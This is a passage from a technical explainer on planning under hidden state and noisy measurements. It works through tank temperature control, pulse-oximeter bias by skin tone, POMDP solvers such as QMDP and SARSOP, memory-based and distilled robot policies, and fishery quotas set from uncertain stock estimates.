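| 1 | 4 | 0.794 | 4.22 | 11% |
| 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 6.76 | 77% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.585 | 1.61 | 61% |

Misjudging the error variance by a factor of four in either direction increases the loss by about a tenth, so ten comparisons with a reference would usually be enough. Larger overestimates also do fairly little harm here. As the assumed variance grows without limit, the correction falls only to 0.367 per degree, because the model still includes the growth of uncorrected deviations. The added loss then levels off at 32%, less than half the added loss from ignoring the noise. Overestimating measurement error does little harm in fisheries too.

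The last row shows that this is not a general rule. If the readings are perfect, assuming an error variance of 4 raises the variance of the deviation by 61%, because the controller leaves deviations that it could have removed completely.

A filter with the wrong noise variance also miscalculates its own accuracy. With an assumed variance of 1, it gives the variance of the deviation as 1.95, but the true value is 4.22. This mistake can be detected from the log, because the readings have a variance of 8.22 and the model predicts 2.95.

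### Adding a constant offset

Now suppose that the thermometer also reads 1 degree too high. Under the rule u = −ky, the average deviation m satisfies

m = (1.2 − k)m − k, which gives m = −k ÷ (k − 0.2).

Under the raw rule, with k = 1.2, the tank averages 1.2 degrees below target. Under the noise-optimal rule, with k = 0.585, it averages 1.52 degrees below, or 1.79 if the designer overestimates the noise variance as 16. A gentler rule reacts less to the false extra degree, but it also corrects less of the resulting true deviation, and in this tank the second effect is larger.

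Correcting for noise therefore makes the bias worse, though it may still reduce the average squared deviation, which is the variance plus m². This average is 6.12 for the noise-optimal rule and 8.20 for the raw one. The rule for an assumed variance of 1 has the lowest of the three, at 6.00, so a designer who underestimated the noise would do slightly better than one who measured it exactly but overlooked the offset. Once the offset exceeds about 1.84 degrees, even the raw rule does better than the noise-optimal one.

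Under the noise-optimal rule, the tank averages −1.52 degrees but the thermometer's readings average −0.52, so the readings show only about a third of the error. An operator might add constant heat until the average reading is zero, but the tank would still be 1 degree too cold. This adjustment would be exactly right if the same readings had come from a heat loss of 0.2 degrees per step rather than a sensor error.

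### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

An offset is rarely the same in every state and for every user. Pulse oximeters are a well-documented example. They shine red and infrared light through a finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. The reference measurement comes from a sample of arterial blood.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had supplied for home use during the covid-19 pandemic. Patients at home followed a policy of seeking medical help at a reading of 94% or below and going to an emergency department at 92% or below. The researchers collected 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements from 903 patients in intensive care, and measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer instead of inferring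 it from ethnicity.

All five models read too high when true saturation was low and too low when it was high. At any given saturation, they also read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin. Under the policy, this small shift led to a large difference in missed cases. When true saturation was 92% or below, the reading was still above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for dark skin, depending on the model, and in 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin. Patients with dark skin had 2.3 to 7.1 times as many missed cases, but fewer false alarms.

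A shift of about one point can more than double how often an oximeter reads far too high. If a patient's true saturation is 91%, an oximeter with normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points will read above 94% about 7% of the time. Adding 1 point to every reading raises that to 16%, but the root mean square error, the usual summary of accuracy, rises only from 2.0 to 2.2 points. Martin and colleagues found the same insensitivity in their data. They criticise the current international standard for relying on this one measure and for requiring tests on only ten people, with no conditions on skin tone.

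*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports experiments on live pigs that offer part of the explanation. Pigment made red-light absorption respond less to changes in oxygen saturation, so the oximeter's output varied less than it should have. This fits an error that grows as oxygen falls.

Results from different hospitals can seem to conflict if they leave out the patient's saturation. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) summarises a study of intensive-care patients in San Francisco, where oximeters often read too low and the bias was less negative for darker skin. This is compatible with the English results, since dark skin raises the reading, which brings it closer to the truth when it is too low. At low saturation the same shift takes it further away. Subtracting a fixed amount for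 dark skin would therefore be wrong for many patients, so the observation model has to depend on saturation, skin tone and the device.

The US FDA has proposed a stricter test in its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). According to Martin and colleagues, the draft recommends at least 150 participants with diverse skin tones, but would still accept a 1.5-point difference across a wide range of tones. That is as large as the worst difference they measured.

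A further problem with an automatic controller is that people may later judge it by the same readings it acts on. *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults* (Douin) reports a trial of 300 patients at four US hospitals. A machine adjusted the oxygen supply using its own oximeter, while a separate hospital oximeter, typically on the patient's other hand, also recorded saturation. Patients on the machine spent 85% of the time in the target range, compared with 63% when staff adjusted the oxygen.

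In its review of the trial, Critical Care Reviews reports that this gain was 28 percentage points on the machine's own oximeter but 14 on the hospital's. A controller steers its own readings, including their errors, towards the target, so those readings can look better than the patient's true saturation. The hospital oximeter has errors too, so 14 points isn't the exact gain either. The improvement was similar across skin tones, but only as measured by oximeters. *Closed–loop oxygen usage during invasive mechanical ventilation of pediatric patients (CLOUDIMPP)*, a trial of automatic oxygen control in children, included nobody with skin darker than type 4 on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, so its data can't be used to build an observation model for the darkest skin.

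### From wrong probabilities to lost reward

In the tank, small mistakes in the noise variance matter little because the variance of the deviation barely changes near the best rule. Policies that choose between a few distinct actions can be more sensitive to such mistakes. In Tiger, suppose the designer measures the hearing as 85% accurate when it is really 80%. Waiting until one side leads by two growls then averages 0.6 per game instead of the 4.0 the designer would expect. Waiting for a lead of three would average 3.5 per game and, although the games take longer, would also be better per step, at 0.59 against 0.15. With 100 labelled growls, the standard error on the accuracy is 3.6 percentage points, so a five-point mistake would not be unusual.

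Milani Fard and colleagues worked out how such sampling errors affect the estimated value of a policy. Their formula carries the variance of each counted probability, which is inversely proportional to the number of samples, through the equations for the policy's value. They tested it on a simulated robot that has to find out which of two rooms its user wants. The robot mishears 15% of the time and can ask again for a penalty of 1. Going to the right room earns 10 and going to the wrong one loses 40. With 1,000 to 5,000 recorded steps, the true value fell within one estimated standard deviation of the estimate, and within two, about as often as it should.

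They then compared asking once with asking until one answer led by two or by three. With enough data, a lead of two was clearly best, but the other two policies remained too close to rank. A designer can use this kind of calculation to decide whether to collect more data before choosing a policy. The calculation assumes that someone has labelled the true states, and is only a rough guide when expectation-maximization has inferred them.

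Ross, Izadi and colleagues, in *Sensitivity Analysis of POMDP Value Functions*, took a worst-case approach. Suppose the rewards are right but the transition or observation probabilities are wrong, and the decision maker uses the wrong model both to compute the policy and to update the belief. Compared with the best policy for the true model, the loss is at most

2γR ÷ (1 − γ)² × D,

where γ is the discount factor, R is the largest reward in absolute terms, and D is the largest total difference between the true and assumed probabilities of what follows any state and action. The loss limit is proportional to the error in the model, so a good enough model guarantees a good policy. One factor of 1 ÷ (1 − γ) arises because the model can be wrong at every step, and the other because each mistake can affect all later rewards.

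In practice the guarantee is often too weak to use. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the multiplier on D is 760. Moving 1.3 percentage points of probability from one reading to another gives a D of 0.026 and a bound of about 20, the most any policy could earn.

Actual losses can be much smaller. Ross and colleagues changed the observation probabilities by up to 0.1 in a 16-square grid, and the expected reward rose from 3.73 to 3.83. This is mild evidence at best, because 15 of the squares looked identical and the sensor provided little information. When they changed the transition probabilities by 20%, the reward fell by 1.12, while their three bounds on the loss were 1.56, 15.6 and 24.96. The printed bounds imply a discount factor of 0.7 or less, at which no policy could earn as much as 3.73, so the close match with the tightest bound may not mean much.

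### When another measurement is worth paying for

Better calibration improves the observation model, and the decision maker may also be able to take a more accurate reading of the current state. This is worthwhile if the expected improvement in later results outweighs the resources the reading takes. Even a perfectly accurate measurement has no value if it could not change any later action.

The tank's exact laboratory measurement, which reduces the expected squared deviation by 2.81 in the next step, also reduces it by 1.66 in the one after and by 0.80 in the third. The total gain is about 5.8, so the operator should never pay more than that. Below a price of 1.15, it is best to measure at every step. At a price of 4, the average cost per step is:

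- 5.00 with a measurement at every step;
- 3.39 with one at every third step, which is the best schedule;
- 3.81 with none.

In that case, measuring all the time is worse than never measuring. The operator can fix the measurement schedule in advance, because in a linear system with Gaussian noise the accuracy of the estimate does not depend on the values of the readings.

In other problems, the best time to measure depends on the current belief about the state. In a preliminary draft, *How and When to Measure Renewable Resources under State Uncertainty*, Kling, Fackler and Springborn (2019) model a fishery manager who can pay to learn from catches, an independent survey, or both. They found that measuring at irregular intervals can be best, and that under some costs, measuring in every period is a substantial over-investment.

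All these calculations assume that the model of how the state changes is right. *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* (Krale, Simão and colleagues, 2023) showed that a *robust policy*, one chosen for its worst result over a range of possible models, may measure less often than one that assumes the model is right.

In one example, the state is either lucky or unlucky. A risky action gives a reward of 1 in the lucky state and −1 in the unlucky state, while a safe action gives 0 in both. Measuring the state reduces the reward by 0.2. If p is the probability of being unlucky, measuring and then taking the risk only when lucky yields 1 − p − 0.2 on average. If the designer knows only that p is at most 0.7, measuring yields an average of 0.1 in the worst case. If p could be as high as 0.9, the worst-case average is −0.1, so the robust policy takes the safe action without measuring.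 But if p is actually 0.5, that policy gives up an average gain of 0.3.

Planning for the worst case makes sense against a real opponent, but Krale and colleagues argue that it is the wrong approach when the range of p is a confidence interval from limited data and the policy has to do well across that range. Their method, *measurement leniency*, keeps the robust policy's other actions but allows extra measurements when they would be worthwhile under a less pessimistic model. In the worst case, this loses at most the total discounted penalty for measuring at every step, which is c ÷ (1 − γ) if each measurement carries a penalty of c. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, that is 0.2.

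In a simulated maze, two lenient policies did slightly worse than the fully robust ones when the real movement probabilities were close to the worst case, and better when conditions were more favourable. Leniency made no significant difference in a larger drone simulation with 39,204 states, and Krale and colleagues left open whether it would help in realistic settings. Their method also assumes that a chosen measurement reveals the state exactly, which is nearly true of an arterial blood sample but not of a second oximeter reading.

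## Computing a policy that allows for what is not seen

Once a designer has an observation model, the next step is to compute a policy that uses it. The methods below all assume that the model, or a simulator built on it, is correct, and guarding against a wrong one is a separate step. They range from reusing an old policy, which needs very little computation, to training a neural network on millions of simulated steps. The methods that need little computation leave something out, but in many problems the omission doesn't matter.

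### Reusing the known-state policy

Keeping the known-state policy and putting a filter in front of it takes the least computation. For the office robot with 400 states, the filter's prediction step takes at most 160,000 multiplications, which a modern computer can do easily. This approach is exactly right for the tank but works badly in Tiger, where the right action depends on the probabilities, not only on the most likely state.

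*QMDP* fixes this problem at almost no extra cost. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced the method. The designer first solves the problem as an ordinary MDP, which gives a value Q(s, a) for every state and action: the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the best known-state policy afterwards. In operation, QMDP averages these values over the belief b and picks the action with the highest average:

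Σₛ b(s) × Q(s, a).

An action that would be disastrous in an unlikely state therefore gets a low score, even if it is the best action in the most likely state. But each Q(s, a) is calculated as if the decision maker will see the true state from the next step on, so collecting information now adds nothing to an action's score.

Tiger seems to contradict this, because QMDP does listen there. A player who could see the tiger would collect 10 at every step, which is worth 200 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. QMDP values the rewards from the next step on at 0.95 × 200 = 190 for every current action, so they cancel when it compares actions. The choice then depends only on the immediate reward, which is −1 for listening and 110p − 100 for opening a door that is safe with probability p. Opening is better only when p is above 0.9, so QMDP listens at 0.5 and 0.85 and opens a door at 0.97, as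 the best policy does.

QMDP chooses to listen for the wrong reason, which is that listening is the least harmful action available. Suppose the player may also wait, which has a reward of 0, leaves the tiger in place and produces no growl. Because listening has a reward of −1, QMDP waits forever and earns nothing, although it estimates the value of doing so at 190. The best policy still listens and is worth 19.4.

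QMDP also undervalues information that it already has. Kaelbling and colleagues found that if the player hears correctly only 65% of the time, the best policy waits until the player has heard five more growls from one side than the other. QMDP opens a door at a lead of four, when the probability that the tiger is on the leading side first exceeds 0.9. It does not account for the tiger moving when a door is opened, after which the player has to start listening again. The average reward per step is −0.80 with a lead of four and −0.62 with a lead of five.

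Pineau and Gordon, in *POMDP Planning for Robust Robot Control*, tested QMDP on a task that depends much more on searching. A nursing robot has to find a person in a building and deliver a reminder. The robot and the person can each be in one of about 25 places, which gives about 625 states. The robot detects the person only within 2 metres, and the person tends to move away when the robot comes near. The reward is −1 for each move, +10 for delivering the reminder to the person, and −100 for delivering it to an empty room. In simulation, QMDP found the person in 35% of trials, while a planner that took future readings into account found the person in all of them.

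### Planning over beliefs

To give information its proper value, a planner has to work out what each possible reading would lead it to do next. The calculation rests on a simple fact about plans. A plan such as "open the right door" has a fixed value in each state, and its value at a belief is the average of those numbers, weighted by the belief. Planners call the list of numbers an *alpha-vector*. With one decision left, Tiger has three plans:

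| Plan | Value if the tiger is on the left | Value if it is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right door | 10 | −100 |
| Open the left door | −100 | 10 |
| Listen | −1 | −1 |

The best achievable value at any belief is the highest of the three averages. A *backup* uses these vectors to compute a vector for one more decision. Suppose the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, two decisions remain, and there is no discounting.

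1. For each action and each possible reading, the planner computes the next belief and finds the best existing vector there. If the player listens and hears a growl from the left, the belief rises to 0.97 and the best plan is to open the right door. A growl from the right returns the belief to 0.5, where the best plan is to listen.
2. The planner works out what this combination is worth in each state. If the tiger is on the left, it is worth −1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35. If the tiger is on the right, it is worth −1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85.
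3. The planner repeats this for the other actions and keeps the vector with the highest value at the current belief. Listening is worth 0.85 × 7.35 + 0.15 × (−16.85) = 3.72. Opening the right door now and listening afterwards is worth −7.5.

Listening twice and ignoring the growls would be worth −2, so the option to act on the first growl adds 5.72. In general, if α with the subscripts a and o is the vector chosen in the first step for action a and reading o, the second step computes

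αₐ(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Σₒ T(s, a, s′) × O(s′, a, o) × αₐ,ₒ(s′).

The planner computed the new vector for one belief, but the vector describes the best two-decision plan for every probability between 0.61 and 0.98.

An exact planner has to find every vector that is best for at least one belief, and the number of candidates grows very fast. Tiger has 27 candidate plans with two decisions left, 2,187 with three and more than 14 million with four. Most are not best for any belief (only five of the 27 are useful), but finding the useful ones takes computation. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) reported that the best exact algorithms had until recently needed hours to solve problems with a dozen states.

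*Point-based* planners do backups only at a sample of beliefs and keep at most one vector for each. The main decision is which beliefs to sample. A robot on a 10 × 10 grid has a belief made up of 100 probabilities, and no sample could cover all their combinations. But a robot that starts from a known belief never reaches most of these combinations, and it reaches even fewer if it acts sensibly.

SARSOP, Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee's planner, is designed to sample only beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. Because that policy isn't known in advance, SARSOP keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value. In Tiger, with a discount factor of 0.95, listening forever gives a lower bound of −20 and the known-state solution gives an upper bound of 200. The true value is 19.4. From the starting belief, SARSOP repeatedly follows the action with the highest upper bound and the reading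 that contributes most to the gap between the bounds. It then does backups along this path and discards beliefs and vectors that the bounds show to be useless. If an action looked good only because its upper bound was too high, the backups lower that bound and the search moves elsewhere.

The user can stop SARSOP at any time and take the best policy so far, along with a bound on how far from optimal it could be at the starting belief. This bound is a strong practical reason to use SARSOP, since neither QMDP nor a trained network provides one. SARSOP and similar programs have handled robot tasks with up to 100,000 states, and fisheries researchers have used SARSOP to compute catch quotas. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* explains that the main requirement is a known model that lists discrete states, actions and readings. A camera image doesn't meet this requirement unless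 it is first reduced to one of a short list of possible readings.

In the search for the missing person, Pineau and Gordon's planner needed 128 sampled beliefs and 1,800 seconds of computation. In one run, the robot reached the entrance to a room twice. It went in the first time and drove on the second, because it had already searched the room. A policy based on the robot's position alone would have produced the same action both times.

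That result has no useful guarantee. The error of a point-based planner is at most the range of the rewards times the largest distance from a reachable belief to the nearest sampled one, divided by (1 − γ)². In this task, with γ = 0.98, the bound is 275,000 times that distance, but no two policies can differ in value by more than 5,500. The bound is therefore uninformative unless every reachable belief is within 0.02 of a sampled one, which is the distance produced by moving one percentage point of probability from one state to another. Pineau and Gordon used the bound to decide where to add beliefs, and it worked well for this purpose.

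Too few sampled beliefs can do more harm than a slightly wrong sensor model. When the simulated robot really detected a nearby person 90% of the time, a policy computed for 90% scored −13.1 on average and one computed for 99% scored −11.3, both using 512 beliefs. With more beliefs, the policy with the correct model did as well as the other one. Anyone comparing two sensor models by the policies computed from them should first check that both computations have converged.

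### Why no method works for every problem

Finding the exact best policy for a POMDP with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Problems in this class are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and every known method takes exponential time on the worst cases. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general. Kurniawati and colleagues cite a proof that computing the best value to within a given percentage is NP-hard, even when an optimal policy would reach only a small set of beliefs. The problem becomes easy if the planner is given a set of points that covers those beliefs. The hard part is finding them, which is why so much of SARSOP is devoted to sampling.

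These are worst-case results, so a particular problem may still be easy. But they rule out a method that is fast and nearly optimal on every problem, unless complexity classes widely believed to be different are equal. A method's success on one problem is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the next. The number of states is also a poor guide to difficulty. A problem with many states can be easy if good policies lead to few distinct beliefs. The need to act on a reading from long ago can make even a small problem hard.

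Much recent theoretical work studies conditions that exclude the hard cases. One is *decodability*, meaning that the last L readings and actions always reveal the current state. Even then, a learner without further help may need a number of trials that grows like the number of actions to the power L. With five actions and L = 10, that is almost 10 million. *To Distill or Decide* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) cites an algorithm by Cai and colleagues that avoids this growth if the learner can see the true states during training. In a broader class of problems, different beliefs about the state must produce noticeably different readings. The known algorithms for that class take somewhat more than polynomial time, and they also do better with access to the true states.

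### How much of the past to keep

A policy can run without computing beliefs if it fits into a *finite-state controller*. The best policy for Tiger fits into one with five memory states: no lead, a lead of one growl on the left, a lead of one growl on the right, and two in which the controller opens a door. Each growl moves the controller from one memory state to another. If hearing is only 65% accurate, the controller needs a lead of five growls before it opens a door, which takes eleven memory states. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that there is no known limit, based on the size of the problem, on how many memory states the best policy may need.

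A simpler form of memory is a *sliding window*, which keeps the last few readings and actions and uses them as the state. Any method for ordinary MDPs can then compute or learn the policy. In the earlier grid world, a window that added one previous reading raised the reward. But a window can waste memory. A player who opens a door in Tiger as soon as the last two growls agree earns 2.3 per game on average, compared with 4.0 for the five-state controller. This player acts the same way after "right, left, left" as after "left, left", although the first sequence is much weaker evidence.

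A window works well when readings from before it have little effect on the current belief. The technical condition is *filter stability*, which requires that two filters that start from different beliefs and receive the same readings end up with nearly the same belief.

Beliefs can converge because the readings are informative. In the tank, the difference between two Kalman filters with different starting estimates is multiplied by 1.2 × (1 − 0.488) = 0.61 at each step. After ten steps, less than 1% of it remains, although an uncorrected deviation in the tank would have grown sixfold. Beliefs can also converge because the world changes at random. New mail reaches the office robot's mailbox with probability 0.2 at each step, so any disagreement between two beliefs about the box shrinks by a fifth, even while the robot is in the hallway.

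Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025) proved in *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces* that the best window-based policy is nearly optimal under filter stability and some smoothness conditions. Their results cover continuous readings such as temperatures, which they first round to a finite set of values. Rounding loses information but makes stability easier to prove. They also showed that Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method for MDPs, converges to a near-optimal policy when it uses windows as states.

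*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) uses a stricter condition. After every possible action and reading, the difference between any two beliefs must shrink by at least a fixed fraction. The error from using a window then falls exponentially with its length, even in the worst case. Tiger violates this condition. If two players give probabilities of 0.03 and 0.15 that the tiger is on the left, one growl from the left moves them to 0.15 and 0.50, so the difference grows from 0.12 to 0.35.

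The number of possible windows also grows exponentially with length. With 5 actions and 10 readings, there are 125,000 windows of length three and more than 300 million of length five. To avoid storing a value for each window, Anjarlekar and colleagues estimate values from a window's features. A designer can also lengthen the window one reading at a time and stop when the reward no longer improves. This can stop too early, because a useful reading may lie further back than the next one.

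### Learning what to remember

A *recurrent neural network* learns its own summary of the past. The summary is a list of numbers that the network updates with each new reading. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise the reward, trains both the update and the choice of action. The designer doesn't have to write down an observation model, as long as the network can be trained on the real system or on a simulator with realistic readings. The network can also learn to gather information, because doing so leads to higher rewards later.

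A controller that learns what to keep in memory needs a large amount of training, and there is no bound on how far the resulting policy is from optimal. Its memory is also hard to inspect. When it makes a mistake, an engineer can't easily tell whether its estimate of the state was wrong or it chose a bad action despite a correct estimate. A belief-based policy makes this easier to diagnose because it estimates the state in a separate step from choosing the action.

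When a task consists of clear stages, a small explicit memory may do better. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as fetching coffee and then going to the office, where the robot's position doesn't reveal whether it already has the coffee. Their program learns a finite-state machine that tracks progress through the stages. A single false "coffee" detection could put the machine in the wrong state, so the program keeps a probability for each state. It beat a recurrent network and performed about as well as hand-built machines. The result may not hold for tasks without stages, such as keeping a robot balanced.

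### Imitating an expert that sees the true state

Another approach, common in robotics, uses a simulator because it provides the exact position and speed of every part, which the real world doesn't. Teams first train an *expert* policy that receives this true state, then train a second policy, the *student*, to choose the same actions using only simulated sensor readings. The student is the policy that runs on the robot. Researchers call this *privileged expert distillation*, and teams have used it for autonomous driving and for walking robots.

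Splitting the work makes it easier. The expert solves an ordinary MDP without interpreting images. The student then gets a correct answer to copy at every step, which is much more informative than an occasional reward.

There are two common ways to train the student. In *behaviour cloning*, it learns from recordings of the expert's runs, so it gets no practice in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. In *DAgger*, the student acts in the simulator and each situation it reaches is labelled with the action the expert would have taken, so the training data include those situations.

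Like QMDP, distillation produces a policy that doesn't act to gather information. An expert that sees the tiger opens the correct door at once and never listens. A student that copies this expert never listens either, so it picks each door half the time and loses 45 per game on average. More training wouldn't help, because the expert never demonstrates listening. One remedy is the *asymmetric actor-critic*, in which the policy is trained on sensor readings by reinforcement learning, while a second network, used only in training, evaluates its actions using the true state. This takes more computation than distillation.

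Song and colleagues asked which route is better when the robot doesn't need to search for information and its readings are good but imperfect. They analysed a simple model, the *perturbed block MDP*. Each state has its own set of possible readings, and no two sets overlap, so a clean reading reveals the state. But with probability δ the reading is corrupted and can be anything, including one from another state's set.

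Two kinds of error matter in this model. One is the error from looking only at the last L readings instead of the whole past. Song and colleagues proved that when δ is below 1/8, the resulting difference in the belief is at most

2 × √S × (8δ)^(L/2),

where S is the number of states. With 100 states and 1% of readings corrupted, the limit is 0.13 for four readings and 0.01 for six, on a scale where 2 means complete disagreement. The formula holds however randomly the state changes. Reinforcement learning on a window depends on this error, so it can improve by using a longer window.

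The other error is the uncertainty about the state that remains even given the whole history, measured as the average probability that the most likely state is wrong. Distillation depends on this error too, because the student has to infer which state the expert observes. The size of the error depends heavily on how random the hidden dynamics are. If the state changes predictably, each reading also gives information about every later state. After a few steps the student can identify the state and recognise a corrupted reading as impossible. Most mistakes then occur at the start, and the total loss from this error is proportional to δ, however long the task lasts.

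When the state jumps at random in every step, earlier readings contain no information about the current state, so the student can't use them to recognise a corrupted reading, however far back it looks. If 1% of readings point to the wrong state and a task lasts 100 steps, the student will choose at least one action meant for another state in 63% of runs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning gets the same corrupted readings, but it isn't trained to match the expert, so it can learn to allow for errors by preferring actions that do reasonably well in several states.

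This is an extreme case, and the proof shows only that the student can't copy the expert exactly. An inexact copy may still earn almost as much reward. Song and colleagues therefore ran experiments with a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid. The policies received only the last few camera images, usually three. These images showed some parts of the state far better than others. A network that predicted the state from them had an error of 0.006 for the angle of an elbow but 0.82 for the turning speed of an ankle, on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

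When movement had no randomness, DAgger achieved the best results on all three bodies and reached them faster than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning did about as well on the walker but worse on the dog and the humanoid. Its shortfall also grew strongly as Song and colleagues lengthened the task from 50 to 450 steps, while DAgger's grew less.

They then added random motor noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and gave the policies two, three or four images. At the higher noise levels, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger on the humanoid and the dog, and its lead generally grew with the noise. More images didn't help DAgger. They sometimes helped reinforcement learning, but it then took longer to train. These results fit the theory, but a further check fits it less well. Song and colleagues estimated how much each task's belief depends on older images.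 The dog had the highest estimate of the three, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the best possible result on the dog. The theory correctly predicts the effect of noise but doesn't explain why one body is harder than another.

The expert that performs best is not always the best teacher. In one experiment, students in a simulator with motor noise of 0.2 imitated experts trained with noise between 0.1 and 0.5. Some experts trained with noise above 0.2 produced better students than the expert whose training noise matched the simulator's. The gain was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog.

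Suppose, for example, that a robot has to place its foot within 5 centimetres of a target, but can't tell from its camera whether the target is at 0 or at 2 centimetres. An expert that sees the target and moves precisely has no reason to aim for the middle of the allowed range. It might step to −5 when the target is at 0 and to 7 when it is at 2. Each step misses if the target is at the other position, so a student that picks between them fails half the time. An expert with unsteady legs aims at the target itself, 0 or 2, to leave room for its own errors. Both of those steps are safe for either target position, so the student no longer needs to know where the target is.

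Song and colleagues admit that such an example doesn't prove a general rule, and that too much noise can make the expert act very differently in neighbouring states. The benefit also disappeared when the student's simulator had no motor noise, where the best expert to imitate was the one trained without noise. A team can try several noise levels with fairly little extra work, since each requires only another expert and another round of imitation. The study provides no evidence about tasks where the robot must search for information.

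### Robots that learn from their own estimates

A simulator isn't always good enough, and a robot that learns in the real world has no access to the true state even during training. Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, taught a small humanoid robot to dribble a ball into a goal using only its onboard sensors. The ball often leaves the camera's view as the robot approaches it. The estimator then supplies a placeholder for the ball's position and the time since the robot last saw the ball.

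Gao and colleagues' policy uses a recurrent network with two ways to update its memory. When the ball is in the camera's view, the network corrects its memory with the new position. Otherwise it predicts where the ball has gone, given how the robot has moved. This is the same predict-and-correct cycle as in a Kalman filter, except that the network learns both parts. They compared it with an ordinary recurrent network, a network without memory, and behaviour cloning. All four had the same inputs and the same 50 demonstrations, and each real-world training run lasted 7,000 actions.

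| Method | Goals during training | Test goals within four minutes each | Average success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-and-correct memory | 9 | 5 of 5 | 59.7% |
| Ordinary recurrent memory | 4 | 4 of 5 | 47.3% |
| No memory | 0 | 0 of 5 | 0.6% |
| Behaviour cloning | 0 | 0 of 5 | 3.9% |

The simulation column averages success over the first 60,000 training steps of five runs, except for behaviour cloning, which doesn't train further. Having some memory clearly helps, but the benefit of the special update is less certain. The real-world comparison rests on one training run per method, and the nine goals took 62 minutes, while the ordinary network's run ended after 40, when the score was five to four. In simulation, the special update led for most of the training, but the two were about equal after 100,000 steps, so the update seems to speed up learning more than it improves the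 final policy.

Estimation errors also affected the training rewards, because the robot computed them from the ball's estimated position. An estimate that wrongly placed the ball in the goal would have earned the full bonus. The researchers limited this effect by rewarding progress only while the camera could see the ball, and they counted real goals separately.

In *NavRL++*, Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026) asked whether a policy can learn to cope with poor estimates by training with them. They trained two policies to steer robots between fixed and moving obstacles, first in a simulator without faults and then with faults added. These included noise in every input, delays of up to 0.1 seconds, and a 30% chance of losing a detected moving obstacle. One policy received only the current estimates, and the other also received those from the previous two seconds. The researchers tested both in simulation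 with similar faults, running 10,000 trials for each setting.

The extra training raised the success rate of the policy with memory from 90.5% to 94.1%, but lowered the rate of the policy without memory from 92.9% to 77.3%. Memory may have helped by letting the policy remember an obstacle when the detector missed it. The results with moving obstacles support this explanation, since the policy with memory gained 6 to 7 percentage points there, while the policy without memory stayed the same or lost about a point. But nearly all of the 15.6-point drop came from settings without moving obstacles, where missed detections play no part, and Xu and colleagues don't explain it. The two policies also used different kinds of network, so memory may not be the only reason for the difference.

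## A full case: fishing quotas set from uncertain stock estimates

Fishery managers can't count the fish, so they set catch limits using estimates that scientists work out from surveys and catch records. Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018), in *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, cite an analysis that put the average error in these estimates at about 36%.

In the simplest models, only the stock size is hidden, so researchers can compute a known-state policy, a cautious rule of thumb and a belief-based policy for the same fishery and compare them. Economists had worked on this problem since the 1970s, but they simplified the measurement error to make it solvable, and this led to some odd advice.

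### Leaving the same amount of fish every year

Fisheries scientists call the stock left in the sea after fishing the *escapement*. Let s be the escapement as a percentage of the carrying capacity, the largest stock that the environment can sustain. In the standard logistic model, next year's stock is

G(s) = s + r × s × (1 − s ÷ 100),

where r is the growth rate. With r = 0.75, an escapement of 50 grows to 68.75, and no other escapement adds more fish. Catching the extra 18.75 every year gives the *maximum sustainable yield*.

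Real growth varies from year to year. Suppose that good and bad conditions multiply G(s) by a random factor z with an average of 1. Reed proved in 1979 that, under fairly general assumptions, this randomness doesn't change the best policy, which is to catch everything above a fixed escapement and close the fishery when the stock is below it. This policy is called *constant escapement*.

The reason is easy to see if every fish sells for the same price. Leaving s fish means catching s fewer now and having zG(s) fish next year. With a discount factor γ, the best s maximises the average of γzG(s) − s. Since z averages 1, this average is γG(s) − s, which doesn't depend on how much z varies. The catch is larger in good years and smaller in bad ones, but the amount to leave stays the same. The examples with r = 0.75 ignore discounting, which lowers the best escapement slightly below 50.

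Reed's proof assumes that the manager knows the stock exactly before setting the quota. Like the known-state rule for the tank, constant escapement removes the whole deviation from the target at once. When the estimate is above the target, each extra point in it raises the quota by a point, even if that point is estimation error.

### A quota that jumps from 1 to 25

Memarzadeh and Boettiger give an example with a target of 50. In four successive years the estimates are 51, 54, 49 and 51, so the quotas are 1, 4, 0 and 1. The fifth estimate is 75, which raises the quota to 25. If the true stock is still about 51, that quota takes about half the fish.

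A manager who remembered the earlier estimates would suspect an error. Suppose the predicted stock from those estimates is 51, with a standard deviation of 5, and survey errors have a standard deviation of 10. A Kalman filter then moves a fifth of the way from the prediction to the new estimate, giving 55.8, which would justify a quota of about 6.

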